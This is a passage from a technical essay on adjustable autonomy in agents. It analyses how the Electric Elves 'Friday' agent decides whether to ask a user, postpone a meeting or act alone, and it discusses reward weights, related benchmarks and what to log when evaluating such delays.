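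The comparison is good evidence that the formulas and the MDP agree about when to ask and when to take over, but weak evidence about delays, because it sets aside eight of the nine delays in the six MDP strategies. The remaining delay adds 0.15 to a value of about 42. Either the formulas miss the main benefit of postponing or the MDP postponed too readily, and the table doesn't show which.

Delaying a large meeting because the user is missing is the hardest case to defend. According to the formulas, the delay nearly halves the value of the plan, yet the MDP would move the meeting twice for someone who mostly listens, before asking. That could be right if she was often on her way, but the other attendees might not have agreed.

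Scerri and colleagues could have used the form through which users forbade actions to forbid every delay before the first question, then recomputed the policy. The resulting drop in expected reward would have been the value of those delays, at least under the MDP's model. They do not report such a test.

The formulas and the MDP also agree partly because the group put the formulas' inputs into the MDP. If both used the same incorrect answer time for a user with a handheld computer, they would still agree.

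One policy that Chalupsky and colleagues describe asks the user before it postpones a meeting. If she has not arrived five minutes before the start, Friday asks her. It waits at the start time, and if she is still missing five minutes later, it postpones the meeting by 15 minutes. By then, punctual colleagues have been in the room for five minutes and have to come back. The calendar shows the same 15-minute delay as if Friday had postponed before they left their desks, but the delay helps the team less.

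Logs from real meetings support one prediction of the formulas, that a good agent would need to use different strategies at different times, including some long ones. Scerri and colleagues counted the actions that Friday took for each meeting, leaving out waiting, and found that the number varied because Friday was doing this.

### What happens when the weights change

The group's experiments that varied one reward-function weight at a time involved no users. They tested whether the policy responds sensibly to its inputs and how much harm a badly chosen weight could do.

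Friday asked its user most often when the price of changing the team's plans was neither low nor high. A small example shows why. Suppose Friday thinks that its user is equally likely to be on time or 15 minutes late, and that she always answers at once:

- If Friday moves the meeting, the team loses the price of the change, c.
- If it leaves the meeting alone, the team loses 10 when she is late, which is 5 on average.
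- If it asks, the interruption loses 1, and Friday then moves the meeting only when she is late, so the average loss is 1 + c/2.

| Price of moving the meeting | Loss if Friday moves it | Loss if Friday leaves it | Loss if Friday asks | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5 | 1.5 | Move it |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 3.5 | Ask |
| 9 | 9 | 5 | 5.5 | Leave it |

Friday should ask when the price is between 2 and 8. Outside that range, the team loses more from the interruption than her answer saves.

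Requests rose and fell in the same way as teammates' time became more valuable, but explaining this takes a slightly different calculation. Let w be the value of one minute of the whole team's time, and suppose there is a 40 percent chance that the user is not coming. If Friday announces that she is coming, the team waits ten minutes whenever she is not, which loses 4w on average. If Friday announces that she is not coming, the team loses her contribution whenever she would have come, which loses 12 on average. Asking her loses 1 for the interruption and an average of a minute and a half of everyone's time, or 1 + 1.5w in total. Asking is the best choice when w is between 0.4 and about 7.3. Above that, her attendance is just as uncertain, but her answer takes too long to be worth the wait.

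When an agent seldom asks, a designer can look at its other actions to tell whether the penalty for coordination changes is too low or too high. If the agent often postpones, the penalty is probably too low. If it often declares people absent, the penalty may be too high, or the agent may value teammates' time too highly.

Electric Elves used a weight of 2 for the disruption of changing plans, 1 for teammates' time and 0.25 for the value of the meeting without the user. Small changes to these weights altered the policy little, so a small error in them would have done little harm. The designers chose the weights themselves, although the system could learn some of its probabilities, such as the chance that a user would arrive on time. The policy's stability does not show that the weights were close to what the attendees really lost.

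### Reproducing other people's results

Scerri and colleagues also tried the formulas on the robot experiments of Goodrich and colleagues, mentioned earlier. They matched each of the four control systems to a strategy and treated neglect as a longer average answer time:

- Direct remote control became H, with the highest decision quality.
- A system in which the operator sets waypoints and the robot finds its own way between them also became H, with a lower decision quality and a wait cost that grows more slowly.
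- A system in which the operator marks regions of interest and the robot can choose its own waypoints became HDH.
- Full autonomy became A, with a lower decision quality than the operator's.

The calculated curves resemble the measured ones mostly because of the order of the decision qualities and the steepness of the wait costs that Scerri and colleagues chose. A strategy that never consults the operator cannot get worse when the operator is slow, so its curve is flat whatever numbers they use. The D in HDH stands for the robot's ability to choose waypoints, which removes the need for the operator to supply them but does not postpone anything. The comparison therefore suggests that the notation can describe quite different systems, but it does not test whether extra time leads to better decisions.

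The article also compares its formulas with LookOut, Eric Horvitz's calendar assistant, which chooses between acting, doing nothing and asking the user. The formulas reproduce LookOut's choices as long as waiting does no harm. One sentence in the article reverses the rule, saying that the agent acts alone when its own decision quality is low. The formulas also predict that the right choice changes once waiting harms the team, a factor LookOut leaves out. This prediction is derived mathematically, and nobody tested it by running LookOut in a team.

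### Comparing delays with no delays

A designer can measure what a delay adds by withholding it at random. Whenever the policy calls for a postponement, the agent postpones the activity in a random half of cases. In the rest, it leaves the schedule unchanged and uses the takeover time that would be best without a delay. The comparison should include only cases where the policy called for a postponement, because the option to postpone doesn't affect users who answer earlier.

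In the worked example, 89 percent of silent users would answer in time with the delay and 49 percent without it. About 20 cases in each group would give an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference that large at the usual 5 percent significance level. At one postponement a day, as in Electric Elves, collecting them would take about six weeks. If the delay raised the share of users who answer in time by only 10 percentage points, the test would need nearly 400 cases in each group, more than Electric Elves could have supplied in seven months.

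These numbers apply to independent cases. If most of the postponements come from a few users, as may have happened in Electric Elves, the test needs more cases, and preferably more people. Each meeting also has to go entirely into one group, because a postponement affects every attendee.

A delay is worthwhile only if it brings enough additional answers to make up for the disruption it causes. In the earlier example with eight colleagues, the user's decision is worth 20 person-minutes more than Friday's. If moving the meeting disrupts each colleague by the equivalent of one minute, the total disruption is 8 person-minutes, so the delay has to bring an additional answer in at least 40 percent of cases.

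### Tests of language-model agents with slow humans

Recent tests of language-model agents cover parts of this problem. *HAS-Bench* (2026) evaluates agents that work with a human, and the tester can configure the human's participation in two ways. The first setting is how much of the work the human leads, in five levels from full automation to human-led work with an agent on call. The second is whether the human clarifies requests, gives feedback on intermediate output, or authorises and vetoes risky actions. A tester could use the vetoes to see whether an agent asks before it cancels a meeting. Neither setting controls how long the human takes to reply.

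*Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026) reports times from CowPilot, a web agent that a person can step in to help. On standard tasks, the agent worked for an average of 93.1 seconds and the person for 23.9. On tasks that users chose freely, the averages were 71.7 and 13.8 seconds. Users had to watch the agent continuously to be ready to intervene, and the study identifies agents' inability to ask for help unprompted as a key limitation. Because users were already watching, the times cover the help itself but not the delay before an absent person notices a question.

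*Robotouille* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Leong and colleagues, 2025) tests whether agents can plan around tasks that overlap, take time or get interrupted. An agent based on GPT-4o completed 47 percent of the tasks that could be done one step at a time and 11 percent of those that required planning around delays. GPT-4o is an old model, so the scores are a poor guide to current agents, but the gap suggests that testers should measure the two skills separately. The delays come from the tasks, not from waiting for a person to decide something.

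Meetings with a missing attendee also combine two kinds of interaction that researchers treat separately. The survey *LLM-Based Human-Agent Collaboration and Interaction Systems* (2025) distinguishes synchronous interaction, in which both sides expect an immediate response, from asynchronous interaction, such as email, in which people reply at their convenience. Friday's user replies at her convenience while her colleagues wait in real time.

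None of these tests is built around a human who answers late while a team waits, and none measures whether the agent postpones or renegotiates the team's activity, though other tests may. Such a test should include cases in which postponing is a mistake. The table scores three simple agents on the worked example. All three ask the user and take over at the best time for their own plan. Their scores differ because of when they postpone.

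| Average answer time | Never postpones | Always postpones at once | Postpones only when worthwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 9.67 | 7.79 | 9.67 |
| 10 minutes | 6.62 | 7.02 | 7.66 |
| 60 minutes | 2.12 | 1.66 | 2.12 |
| Average | 6.14 | 5.49 | 6.48 |

The agent that always postpones would rank above the one that never does in a test with only ten-minute users, but below it in a test with all three kinds of user.

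### What to log

Electric Elves recorded how many meetings moved and who moved them, but a designer needs more than that to judge whether the delays were worthwhile. For every decision in which the agent could have postponed the activity, it should record:

- when and how it asked the user, and what it knew about where she was
- when she answered, or that she never did, and whether the answer really came from her
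- what the agent would have decided on its own, what she decided, and when she actually arrived
- when it postponed, by how much, how often the activity had already moved, and when each attendee received the notice
- how the time gained ended, whether with an answer, her arrival, a takeover by the agent or an activity that never took place
- how long the attendees waited, and what they thought of the change
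- which cases the random comparison left without a delay

Recording a user's answer separately from her arrival is most useful for checking the model. If users in the log who ask for 15 more minutes are still late a third of the time, a model that treats their answers as correct overestimates the value of both the user's decision and the delay. If users often arrive during the delay without having answered, the delay gives them time to travel, and its length should depend on how far away they are instead of how quickly they reply.

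The log should also include the agent's forecasts. If the agent predicts a 78 percent chance of an answer within 15 minutes, but only 30 percent of such users answer in that time, its answer-time estimate is wrong, and the designer can correct it before looking at the weights. Waiting times need the most care, because an agent that reads calendars will record no wait for colleagues who walked to the meeting room before they saw the notice. Room sensors or a brief question to the attendees would catch this.
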